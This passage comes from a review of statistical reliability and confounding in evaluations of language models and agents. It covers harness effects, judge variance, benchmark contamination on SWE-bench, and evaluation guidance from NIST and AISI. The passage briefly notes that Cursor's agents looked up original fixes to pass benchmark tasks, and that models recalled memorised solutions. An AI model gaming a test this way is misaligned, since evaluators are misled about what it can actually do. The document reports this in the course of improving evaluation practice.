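| 2 | 150 | 300 | 0.79 |
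| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 6 | 17 | 102 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.90 |

Spreading about 100 attempts over six harnesses instead of two helps more than running an unlimited number of tasks in two. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.77 puts a random pair of models in the right order 84% of the time. This figure would be 90% at a reliability of 0.90 and 50% at a reliability of 0.

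The reliability formula depends on the claim being made. When a buyer is ranking complete systems, differences between harnesses and the fit between model and harness both count as signal. If the example also includes a variance of 0.5 for harnesses and 1 for task by harness, the signal is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the noise is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50 = 0.11. The reliability for ranking systems with the same 50 tasks is then 0.95.

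### What existing agent leaderboards can support

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks. Of these attempts, 29,923 come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public leaderboard run by researchers at Princeton. The ranges below are for those nine benchmarks. The other 13 form a small second dataset used to check one of the results.

Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. With unlimited tasks, reliability for ranking models would rise by at most 0.097. The table shows four of the nine benchmarks.

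| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Models | Model-harness pairs tested | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 45 | 3 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
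| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 2 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The two benchmarks with the most tasks are the worst of the four for ranking models. Online-Mind2Web has a reliability of 0.148, which corresponds to ordering a random pair of models correctly about 63% of the time. But it works very well for a buyer who wants to know which of the tested systems does best on similar tasks.

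Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly chosen harnesses would agree about the models if both ran the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are close to the reliabilities for models in the table, as expected from the formulas when each model runs in only one harness. The table therefore seems to describe rankings based on a single harness, and rankings averaged over several would be more reliable.

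With as many tasks as Online-Mind2Web has, an agreement of 0.151 means that the model-by-harness variance is about 5.6 times the variance between models, so an evaluator would need about 17 harnesses to reach a reliability of 0.75. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577, which is compatible with anything from 3 to about 750 harnesses.

This imprecision is the main weakness of the results. Each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, usually a general one and one built for that benchmark, so they are hardly a random sample of the harnesses people use. On USACO, 13 models produced only 14 model-harness pairs, so only one model ran in both harnesses. The estimated interaction between models and harnesses on that benchmark depends on that one model and on the analysis's starting assumptions. The finding that the leaderboards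 are much better at ranking systems than at ranking models is more trustworthy than any single coefficient, because it holds on all nine benchmarks.

A coefficient also depends on which models are in the sample. If the models in the worked example were closer together, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, the reliability would fall from 0.77 to 0.62 with the same tasks and harnesses. A benchmark that separated last year's models well may therefore separate this year's leaders poorly if they are closely matched.

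### The largest component may not need controlling

When Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks, differences in difficulty between tasks accounted for about 33% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between benchmarks for another 26%. Models accounted for about 3%, and the interaction between model and harness for about 1%. Running every model on the same tasks removes task difficulty, the largest of these factors, from the comparison. The smaller interactions involving the model need more attention because they can change how the models rank.

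Changing the harness often changed which tasks an agent solved without making it better overall. The harness's effect probably varied more from task to task than the model's did (84% probability). Comparing two models on different subsets of tasks, each in its own harness, could therefore mislead an evaluator even if the two harnesses are equally good on average.

For claims about general ability as an agent, the choice of benchmark is a factor to vary. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability would be about 0.44 using one benchmark and 0.75 using all nine. Their adjusted model scores had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of each model's scores. This is encouraging, but each comparison used only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements was clearly distinguishable from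 chance.

### Judges, prompts and temperature

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same theory to sources of noise other than harnesses, including prompts, temperatures and judge models. For two of the benchmarks, Messing collected new scores in small crossed experiments and estimated how much each factor added to the uncertainty in the average score.

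| Source of uncertainty | AILuminate (safety of responses) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, including its interactions | 73% | No judge |
| Differences between questions in the same category | 21% | 72% |
| Prompt wording | Under 0.5% by itself | 2.7%, including its interactions |

AILuminate needs a judge model to decide whether a response is safe. Most of the 141 responses were clearly safe, and the three judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline cases. MMLU has an answer key, so its uncertainty came mostly from which questions were in the sample. Temperature mattered little on either benchmark. An evaluator who can afford extra runs should therefore use more judges on AILuminate and more questions on MMLU.

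These percentages depend on the design as well as the benchmark. The MMLU figure is for scores averaged over four prompts, and averaging cancels some of the effect of wording. With one prompt, the prompt's share would be roughly 10% instead of 2.7%.

Fixing a factor at one setting can also make a margin of error misleading. Suppose a judge prefers a model's answers 2 percentage points more often than the average judge would. With 100 comparisons, a 95% interval is wide enough to include the average judge's figure about 93% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, the interval is much narrower but still centred on this judge's figure, so it includes the average judge's figure only about 55% of the time. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where intervals based on one judge and one prompt included the average of all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons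 per model.

Messing also reanalysed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models and six harnesses. The leaderboard's margins of error include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and by those margins 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models are separated. Once Messing included the variation between tasks and the interaction between model and harness, none of the pairs was clearly separated. The interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which alone would make the gap between two models in one harness vary by 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. A lead of less than about twice that, or 10 points, in a single harness is therefore weak evidence that one model is better across harnesses like these six.

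Messing treats prompts as a random sample from a wider population, but treats judges as fixed because evaluators usually pick them deliberately. Hardy and colleagues treat harnesses as a random sample. Whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Someone who will always use the same judge doesn't need a margin of error that covers other judges, but a public claim that a model is safe probably does.

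### Variation between questions and between attempts

A mixed model is a regression that estimates variance components as well as average effects. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used mixed models to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks. They separated the variance due to differences between questions from the variance due to a language model's inconsistency when it answers the same question again. The report also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions.

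NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set asks about small tables of data on penguins, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the penguin questions.

An invented example shows why an evaluator would care how variance divides between questions and attempts. At 83% accuracy, a single attempt has a variance of 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. Suppose that in one set of 200 questions, 0.12 of this variance is between questions and 0.02 is between attempts at the same question, and that in another set the two amounts are swapped.

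| | Mostly between questions | Mostly between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for these 200 questions, one attempt each | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Standard error for similar questions, one attempt each | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Standard error for similar questions, ten attempts each | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |

Ten attempts per question would barely reduce the error on the first set, but would halve it on the second. Two benchmarks with the same average score can therefore need different designs, and an evaluator needs repeated attempts at some questions to find out which design is better.

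Keller and colleagues found that mixed models gave narrower margins of error than simple averages for claims about similar questions. Mixed models require more assumptions, such as how question difficulties are distributed, but evaluators can check some of these against the data. Mixed models also estimate how hard each question is, which can help evaluators find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty for AI models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers assigned.

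### Comparing models that other people trained

Variance components describe how much scores vary, but many researchers want to know why one model beats another, for example whether a new training method helped. Few can afford the ideal experiment, which is to train the same large model with and without the method, so they often compare released models instead. This comparison is again open to confounding in the strict sense. Developers don't choose training methods at random, and their reasons for choosing a method may also affect the score.

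In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that every cheap substitute for a large training experiment adds assumptions that could make its conclusions wrong.

| Cheap substitute | Main threat |
|---|---|
| Train small models instead of large ones | The effect may differ at the larger size |
| Fine-tune a finished model instead of retraining it | Fine-tuning may have a different effect from the original training |
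| Compare models that other people released | Other differences between the models may explain the result |
| Compare documents that were and weren't in one model's training data | Training on one document can change how the model handles the others |

Release date often confounds comparisons of released models. Newer model families have newer designs and need less computing power to reach a given score. But König and colleagues cite evidence that developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks, so better designs may not explain the whole improvement.

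An analyst can use the back-door criterion to choose which factors to adjust for, but can only adjust for factors that somebody recorded. Developers often keep the contents of their training data secret, even when they release the model.

Interactions also complicate analyses of existing scores. König and colleagues note that the best choice of training data can change when other training settings change, so a method may help one model family and harm another. Pooling families gives an analyst more data but averages over these differences. Estimating a separate effect for each family would avoid this averaging, but most families have too few documented models.

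### The base model as a common cause

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, control for the base model, a common cause that analysts can usually identify. Most entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests models that anyone can download, are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. The base model affects every skill of its fine-tuned versions, so a strong one could make two skills rise together across the leaderboard even if neither affects the other. Jin and colleagues therefore analyse the versions of each base model separately, then look for a causal structure that the base models share.

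They never observe the skills directly. Their method infers them from scores on six benchmarks, using three main assumptions:

- A few hidden capabilities determine the benchmark scores through a linear formula that is the same for every base model.
- The capabilities affect each other in the same order in every base model, although the strength of the effects may differ.
- Among versions of one base model, the outside influences on each capability are nearly independent of the influences on the others.

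Without assumptions like these, correlations between the scores couldn't show which capability affects which. Jin and colleagues found a chain of three capabilities, in which general problem-solving affects instruction-following and instruction-following affects mathematics.

Three components account for about 97% of the variation in the six scores, so a small number of capabilities is plausible. The evidence for the arrows is weaker. Jin and colleagues started with the eight most common base models, kept five with similar patterns of scores, and then dropped one of those because the structure fitted the remaining four better. Because they chose the four partly for their fit, the good fit does little to confirm the assumptions. They limit their causal conclusions to those four base models.

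The third assumption is the most doubtful. A team that fine-tunes a model to follow instructions may also add mathematics problems to the training data. The two skills would then improve together even if neither caused the other. Comparing versions of the same base model wouldn't rule this out, because the leaderboard doesn't record what each team added.

To test whether instruction-following ability causally affects mathematical ability, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and measured how their scores on other benchmarks changed.

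| Base model | Instruction-following, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B (not one of the four) | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Jin and colleagues consider these results supportive, and expected a smaller effect in Llama models than in Qwen models. The two Qwen models improved at mathematics. But Llama-3-8B gained 38 points in instruction-following and none in mathematics, which is evidence against the arrow for that model unless it was too weak at mathematics for any benefit to show. An evaluator can learn more about the arrow from this small experiment than from the analysis of the whole leaderboard.

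Which factors to control depends on the direction of causation between them. If following instructions helps a model score well on mathematics tests, for instance by giving answers in the expected format, then instruction following is a mediator between fine-tuning and the mathematics score. An evaluator should then adjust for it only to measure mathematical reasoning apart from formatting.

An evaluator comparing fine-tuning methods should compare models with the same base. Score patterns differed enough between base models that Jin and colleagues predicted missing scores for versions of Qwen2.5-14B more accurately from other versions of it than from the whole leaderboard.

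### When a model has seen the test

A model's exposure to test questions during training is a good example of a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose that 80% of the models trained with a new method had seen a benchmark's answers, compared with 20% of other models, because the method is recent and so is the practice of training on public code. If exposure adds 15 points, the new method will appear to add 0.6 × 15 = 9 points even if it does nothing. Exposure didn't cause anyone to choose the method, but it lies on a back-door path:

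training method ← release date → exposure to the test → score

Adjusting for exposure would block this path. If the method itself involves collecting more public code, however, exposure is also partly a mediator.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to detect whether models had already been exposed to the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of the 500 tasks for up to 15 turns, to try to elicit details that the questions hadn't supplied. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini produced details of both the problem and the fix from little more than a task's identification number.

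This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many. A model may have learned from a fix without being able to repeat it. Adjusting for the results of such questioning would therefore remove only part of the confounding. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but not how much more likely. Some of the difference could arise because widely discussed bugs are easier both to remember and to fix.

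Exposure interacts with faults in the tasks. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and the engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Many had tests that required details the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test, while an equally skilled model that has never seen the fix will probably fail.

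GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an option that the tests required but the task description didn't specify, along with the software version that had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by skill or lucky guesses, but differences in models' exposure to the tasks could be as large as the improvements developers reported.

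Replacing the benchmark can introduce other problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less evidence of exposure, but later audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Automated review found faults in 27.4% of the tasks and human reviewers found them in 34.1%, so the best models, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of the faulty tasks.

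Tests that are too lenient can't fully explain this. They were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the automated review and 9.4% according to the human reviewers. Even a model that passed all of those tasks and every sound one would score only about 75% to 77%. At least 3 points must have come from tasks with other faults, such as tests that reject correct solutions. The models may have guessed what those tests required, remembered the original fix, or looked it up, as Cursor's agents did.

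Evaluators have two better ways to control exposure than trying to measure it. They can write new tasks and keep them private, which fixes exposure to those tasks at zero for every model, or they can give every model the same preparation. König and colleagues describe a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who fine-tuned each released model on data relevant to the test before comparing them. The comparison showed that preparation for the test explained much of the newer models' apparent efficiency. However, it measured how well the models adapt rather than what they can do as released, so it would be a poor way to choose a model to use without further fine-tuning.

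### Factors missing from the records

If a factor never varied across the collected scores, its variance component can't be estimated from them, however much the factor matters. Leaving it out of the reliability formula amounts to assuming that its interaction with the model being evaluated is zero.

Messing's MMLU results show that including a single setting can greatly change a factor's estimated share of the uncertainty. Across four prompts with average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, prompt wording accounts for 2.7% of the uncertainty. Messing also tried a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Excluding the fifth prompt was reasonable because it changed the answer format as well as the wording. But an evaluator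 who saw only the 2.7% figure might conclude that prompts don't need checking.

Testing two settings of a factor is not much better than testing one for estimating how much scores vary across its settings in general. If the average quality of harnesses is normally distributed, the 95% interval for its variance, estimated from two randomly chosen harnesses, runs from about a fifth of the estimate to 1,000 times the estimate. Adding more models or tasks doesn't solve this problem.

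When a factor varies without being recorded, its effects end up in other components. If each team on a leaderboard chose its own token limit, and teams that used one harness tended to allow more tokens, the analysis would attribute the effect of the extra tokens to the harness. If the token limits were unrelated to any recorded factor, their effect would add to the residual and look like random variation. *AI Cartography* (2026) extends the analysis to several facts that leaderboards record, including a model's architecture, who contributed the entry, and how they tuned and deployed the model. Including the contributor can account for some of the effects of a team's unrecorded habits, but it doesn't show which habit mattered.

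Similar limits apply to the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the data can't show whether such a harness is good in general or just suits that benchmark. Evaluators also rarely repeated an attempt with the same model, harness and task, so the residual combines luck with any interaction among the three. Hardy and colleagues say their results don't support causal claims about replacing one harness with another.

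Recording the token limit, harness version and exact prompt for every run would take very little effort and let later analysts estimate the effects of any settings that varied. To estimate the effect of a factor that never varied, they would need new runs, ideally in a crossed experiment that includes the factors most likely to interact with it.

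## Written guidance and how evaluators follow it

Evaluators who can't run their own experiments on which factors matter can follow written guidance from governments and research institutes. This guidance is helpful for deciding what a score is for and for tuning prompts without inflating the result, but much less helpful for dealing with interactions between factors. Many published scores also come without even the basic settings a reader would need to check them.

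### The main documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary practices for testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. NIST took comments until March 31 and appears not to have published a final version yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presents a newer draft, from November, about how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks.

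According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST asks evaluators in its January draft to write down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. Evaluators should also report standard errors or confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST singles out internet access as an important choice because a model may use it to look up the answers.

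*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Under its former name, it ran the joint exercise in which three institutes got different scores on GSM8K. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced *Best Practice* in July as the Network's first document of its kind.

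The document does not formally cover agents, although the Network says that many of its practices also apply to them. For harness design and other questions specific to agents, the Network refers evaluators to the NIST draft, METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* and two academic papers. Its own detailed advice is therefore mostly for tests in which the harness, one of the most troublesome factors, is minimal or absent.

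AISI also summarises its own elicitation checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result is internally valid if it is correct for the conditions of the test, externally valid if it also holds in real use, and reproducible if someone else can get it again. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the others, as the problem of accidental controls shows.

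### The same scoring, but not always the same prompt

The Network divides an evaluation into generating the answers and scoring them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model.

Using the same grader doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because its error rate can depend on which model it is grading. Suppose models A and B each answer half the questions correctly, and a judge model accepts 10% of A's wrong answers but only 2% of B's. A will score 55% and B 51%. The Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. To detect this interaction, the sample has to include enough answers from each model to estimate the judge's error rate separately for each.

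The Network also allows evaluators to refine a scoring rubric after seeing early answers. Models are then scored by the same standard only if evaluators apply the final rubric to every model's answers, including those they have already scored.

For generation, however, the right choice depends on which claim the evaluation targets. Evaluators can hold prompts and settings constant to measure how models perform under one fixed setup, or tune them for each model to estimate its best achievable performance. The Network points out that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

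"Best achievable" is vague until the evaluator says who is trying to achieve it. AISI uses elicitation to estimate what different malicious actors could get out of a model, given their technical skill, knowledge and computing resources. Estimating what an amateur with one laptop could do would require a different amount of tuning than estimating what a well-funded team could do, and possibly a different harness.

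Evaluators who want to compare several models' capabilities can hold the tuning procedure constant instead of the prompt. For example, they might allow each model 20 attempts at a better prompt and the same computing budget. The prompts will then differ, but no model will have had more help than another. The Network sets no such rule, so an evaluator could work harder on a favoured model.

### Tuning without inflating the score

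Combining the Network's procedure with AISI's gives the following steps.

1. Choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a small pilot. AISI asks for all three. Without a baseline, evaluators can't tell how much the tuning helped, and choosing the analysis beforehand stops them from picking whichever one gives the most impressive result.
2. Divide the benchmark into three sets with no items in common, and record how the items were allocated. This has to happen before tuning, since an evaluator who knows which items the model fails could put them in the set that doesn't count.
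3. Experiment by hand on an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items. Reading a few answers closely can reveal that the model misunderstands the task or writes its answer in the wrong place, before the evaluator has spent much on full runs.
4. Compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items. A larger set makes it less likely that a prompt wins by luck.
5. Log every iteration, including what changed, why, and how it affected the results. The Network wants this record so that other people can judge whether the final setup was a fair test. AISI's researchers also report changes that didn't help, which saves colleagues from repeating them.
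6. Stop tuning, run the final setup on the evaluation set, and report only that score. This set is typically 20% to 30% of the items, and evaluators shouldn't look at it before this step.

The last step removes the upward bias that comes from picking the highest score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on one model, and noise gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the evaluator tries only two such prompts on a competing model, the higher score will be only about 1.1 points too high. This gives the first model a false advantage of about 2.6 points, which disappears on new items. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

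Keeping the sets separate doesn't correct for a difference in effort. If 20 attempts produce a prompt that really is better, the gain will carry over to the evaluation set, and the model that got only two attempts will still be at a disadvantage. Readers can notice this from the log.

The recommended percentages also work badly on small benchmarks.

| | All items | Items left for the final score | Standard error on all items | Standard error on the final set |
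|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, score near 77% | 198 | About 48 | 3.0 points | 6.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, score near 60% | 89 | About 21 | 5.2 points | 10.7 points |

With 21 tasks, an evaluator could confirm only very large differences. The Network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. An evaluator could instead tune on a different benchmark of the same ability, or divide the items into four parts, tune on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The second method counts every item towards the final score, but the evaluator has to tune four times, and the score describes the tuning procedure rather than any single prompt.

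A held-out set from the same benchmark shares the benchmark's peculiarities, so a prompt tuned to the format of its questions may do just as well on the held-out questions and still fail with real users. Holding out questions protects against choosing a prompt that scored well by luck, but testing whether the gain carries over to other conditions requires a second source of tasks.

### How the guidance compares with the causal arguments

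Guidance could ask for several things, based on the causal and statistical arguments in earlier sections. The table shows how far three of the documents ask for them. The NIST column relies partly on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a detailed response to the draft by researchers there.

| | NIST draft | Network document | AISI elicitation protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
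| Stated target claim | Yes, the ability measured and the intended use | Yes, the purpose, the ability measured and what is excluded | Partly, through the choice of analysis |
| Causal graph | Not in Princeton's account | No | Not in AISI's summary |
| Crossed factors | Sensitivity analyses, but no crossing in Princeton's account | No | Not in AISI's summary |
| Randomised run order | Not in Princeton's account | No | Not in AISI's summary |
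| Noise floor | Repeated trials and margins of error | Repeated trials and margins of error | A baseline and a pilot, which could provide one |
| Search for unlisted factors | Debugging, and releasing transcripts as an emerging practice | Reading transcripts, automated scans and comparison with published scores | Finding and fixing serious failures |

The missing causal graph matters least, because an evaluator who decides which model runs in each trial has no back-door paths to block. People who reuse leaderboard scores would still benefit from drawing a causal graph.

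Leaving out crossed factors is more serious, because repeated trials in one harness can't show whether a different harness would reverse the ranking. Princeton University's comment quotes a warning in the NIST draft that the analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format", even though such factors can shift results. The warning is useful, but evaluators also need a way to find out when it applies, such as running two of the models in a second harness.

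The Network warns that a commercial provider may change how it serves a model without the evaluator noticing. Randomising the order of runs would protect against this and would take almost no extra effort.

The Network's advice on looking for unlisted factors is better. It recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, and investigating any large gap between an evaluator's results and published ones. Comparing results worked in the GSM8K exercise, where nobody would have found the faulty settings without another institute's score.

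However, the Network suggests using the exploratory set for this comparison, and its 2 to 5 items are far too few. Suppose a model should solve 80% of tasks, but a fault in how the provider serves it lowers this to 60%. On five items, the faulty version would get three or fewer right about 66% of the time, and the correctly served version would do so about 26% of the time. The tuning set is much better for this comparison.

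Agreement with a published score can also be misleading. If evaluators look for faults only when their score seems wrong, they will miss errors that cancel out and errors they share with the original developer. Reading some transcripts from runs that look normal would help them find the errors that cancel out, and sometimes the shared ones.

### Princeton's case for measuring reliability

Researchers at Princeton sent NIST their comment on the last day of the comment period. They support the draft's structure but want NIST to treat reliability as a goal of evaluation alongside capability. They divide it into four parts:

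- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness to changes in wording, data formats and infrastructure
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures do.

A single run doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. Suppose agent A always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while agent B has a 70% chance on every task. Each will score about 70% on a single run. If both attempt every task five times, A will succeed all five times on 70 tasks, and B on only about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). A company could use A for the 70 tasks it can do and find another solution for the rest, but B might fail on any task.

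Researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. They use five runs per task. They also recommend rephrasing prompts, reordering data fields and deliberately causing server errors. This recommendation comes closest in the comment to testing factors systematically, because it shows which changes a given agent can tolerate. Evaluators would need to apply the same changes to two agents to learn whether the changes affect the comparison between them.

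Their evidence is a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary. The study used few benchmarks and older models, so the gap may not be as large today. The argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on this trend, because one run per task can't distinguish A from B however capable they are.

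Errors in a benchmark can affect reliability measures more than they affect accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer loses a point and also looks overconfident. Removing tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench improved the predictability scores of almost all agents.

How much testing an evaluation needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. Researchers at Princeton University distinguish automation, where nobody checks the agent's work, from augmentation, where a person does. They suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for augmentation but not for automation. Consistency matters less when an evaluator is asking whether a model can ever find a dangerous software flaw, because one success in five attempts may be enough to cause concern.

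### Publishing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody should compare agents' scores on long tasks unless the evaluators have disclosed the harness. In one of their main examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness, which scored from 41.0% to 45.9%.

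These figures, from a public leaderboard, are good evidence that the harness is too important to leave out, but weaker evidence that harnesses generally matter more than models. The same company makes Claude Code and Claude, so the harness may suit the model unusually well. Zhang and colleagues also limit their argument to models of similar ability. This makes the harness look more important by comparison, as it does in their own experiment.

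Another of their examples doesn't support their conclusion. Adding a search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of two models, which they describe as a visible interaction. But if every model gained between 2.1 and 2.2 points, the interaction was at most 0.1 points. The order could have reversed only if the two models were almost tied or if only one of them had the tool.

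They consider a comparison valid if evaluators either use the same harness for every model, or test every model with each of several harnesses and report the size of the interaction between model and harness and the number of ranking reversals. They don't want the whole field to adopt one standard harness, because its design would favour some models and hide improvements in harnesses.

Zhang and colleagues also reject the idea that the harness's influence will average out over enough benchmarks. They are right that more benchmarks can't show whether the model or the harness produced a particular score. Their argument is less convincing for rankings. If all models share a harness on each benchmark, and different harnesses help different models, averaging over benchmarks will cancel out some of the advantages. Averaging won't help if one developer always submits its model in a better harness.

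Disclosure lets readers spot an unfair comparison but doesn't correct it. Suppose a leaderboard lists Opus at 55.4% in Claude Code and a rival at 50% in SEAL. A reader who knows the harnesses can see that Opus's lead might come from Claude Code. Subtracting 9.5 points from Opus's score gives only its score in SEAL, where it would trail the rival by about 4 points. A buyer who plans to use Claude Code needs to know how the rival would score there, which remains unknown.

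김 (2026), in *오픈AI 노엄 브라운 “지금 AI 평가는 틀렸다”…한국에 던진 경고*, reports a speech in Seoul by Noam Brown, a vice president of research at OpenAI. Brown called current evaluation methods effectively wrong and said evaluators should publish the cost, time and number of tokens behind each answer along with the score. Readers could then decide whether a 3-point lead justifies using ten times as many tokens. This fits the earlier advice to record mediators such as token use instead of fixing them.

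### When a lighter protocol is good enough

Cost is the best argument against asking evaluators for more. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model in one harness. Testing ten models in four harnesses would cost roughly $142,000, and each new model would add $14,200.

The Network recognises that outside evaluators often have little money, and it lists cost control as a design principle, alongside comparability and external validity. It says it is still an open question whether lower-compute versions of an evaluation count as good practice. It also leaves open which of its recommendations evaluators with little money should prioritise.

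An evaluator can save money by making a narrower claim, since a claim about one named harness and token limit doesn't require tests in other harnesses. A small pilot can also show whether a larger experiment is worthwhile. Testing two models in each of two harnesses, with one attempt at each of the 71 tasks, would cost $2,840. The interaction contrast would have a standard error of up to 12 points. That is precise enough to detect the reversal between DeepSeek and MiniMax on LOCA-Bench, where the contrast was more than 50 points, but not a contrast of 10 points.

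The other steps take too little compute or staff time to justify skipping them. Stating the target claim, shuffling the runs and saving the settings require no extra model runs. Reading transcripts takes staff time, but a few dozen would often be enough to find a fault that affects many tasks.

### How one organisation runs benchmarks

Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, gpt-oss, on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but reruns of a single setup varied about as much, so the experiment couldn't show that either factor mattered. Epoch AI concludes that prompts usually have little effect on modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one, but much larger effects on agents.

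On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI says the harness affects overall performance on this benchmark the most. The same account also calls the model provider the biggest source of variation, especially for open models, which many companies host. Both could be true of different tests, since GPQA-Diamond needs no harness. But the account doesn't compare combinations of harnesses and providers, so it doesn't show which matters more for an open model working as an agent.

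Some provider problems would be hard to guess from a list of settings. Several companies cut off answers before the limit the evaluator had requested. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss on Amazon's service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting wasn't passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who reported "high effort" would have described what they requested rather than how the model was tested.

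Providers also served GLM-4.6, a newer model, noticeably worse than established ones such as Qwen3. Evaluators want to publish results for new models quickly, so they tend to test them when these faults are most common. Comparisons with older models could therefore underrate a new open model. Repeating the test a few weeks later would show whether this had happened.

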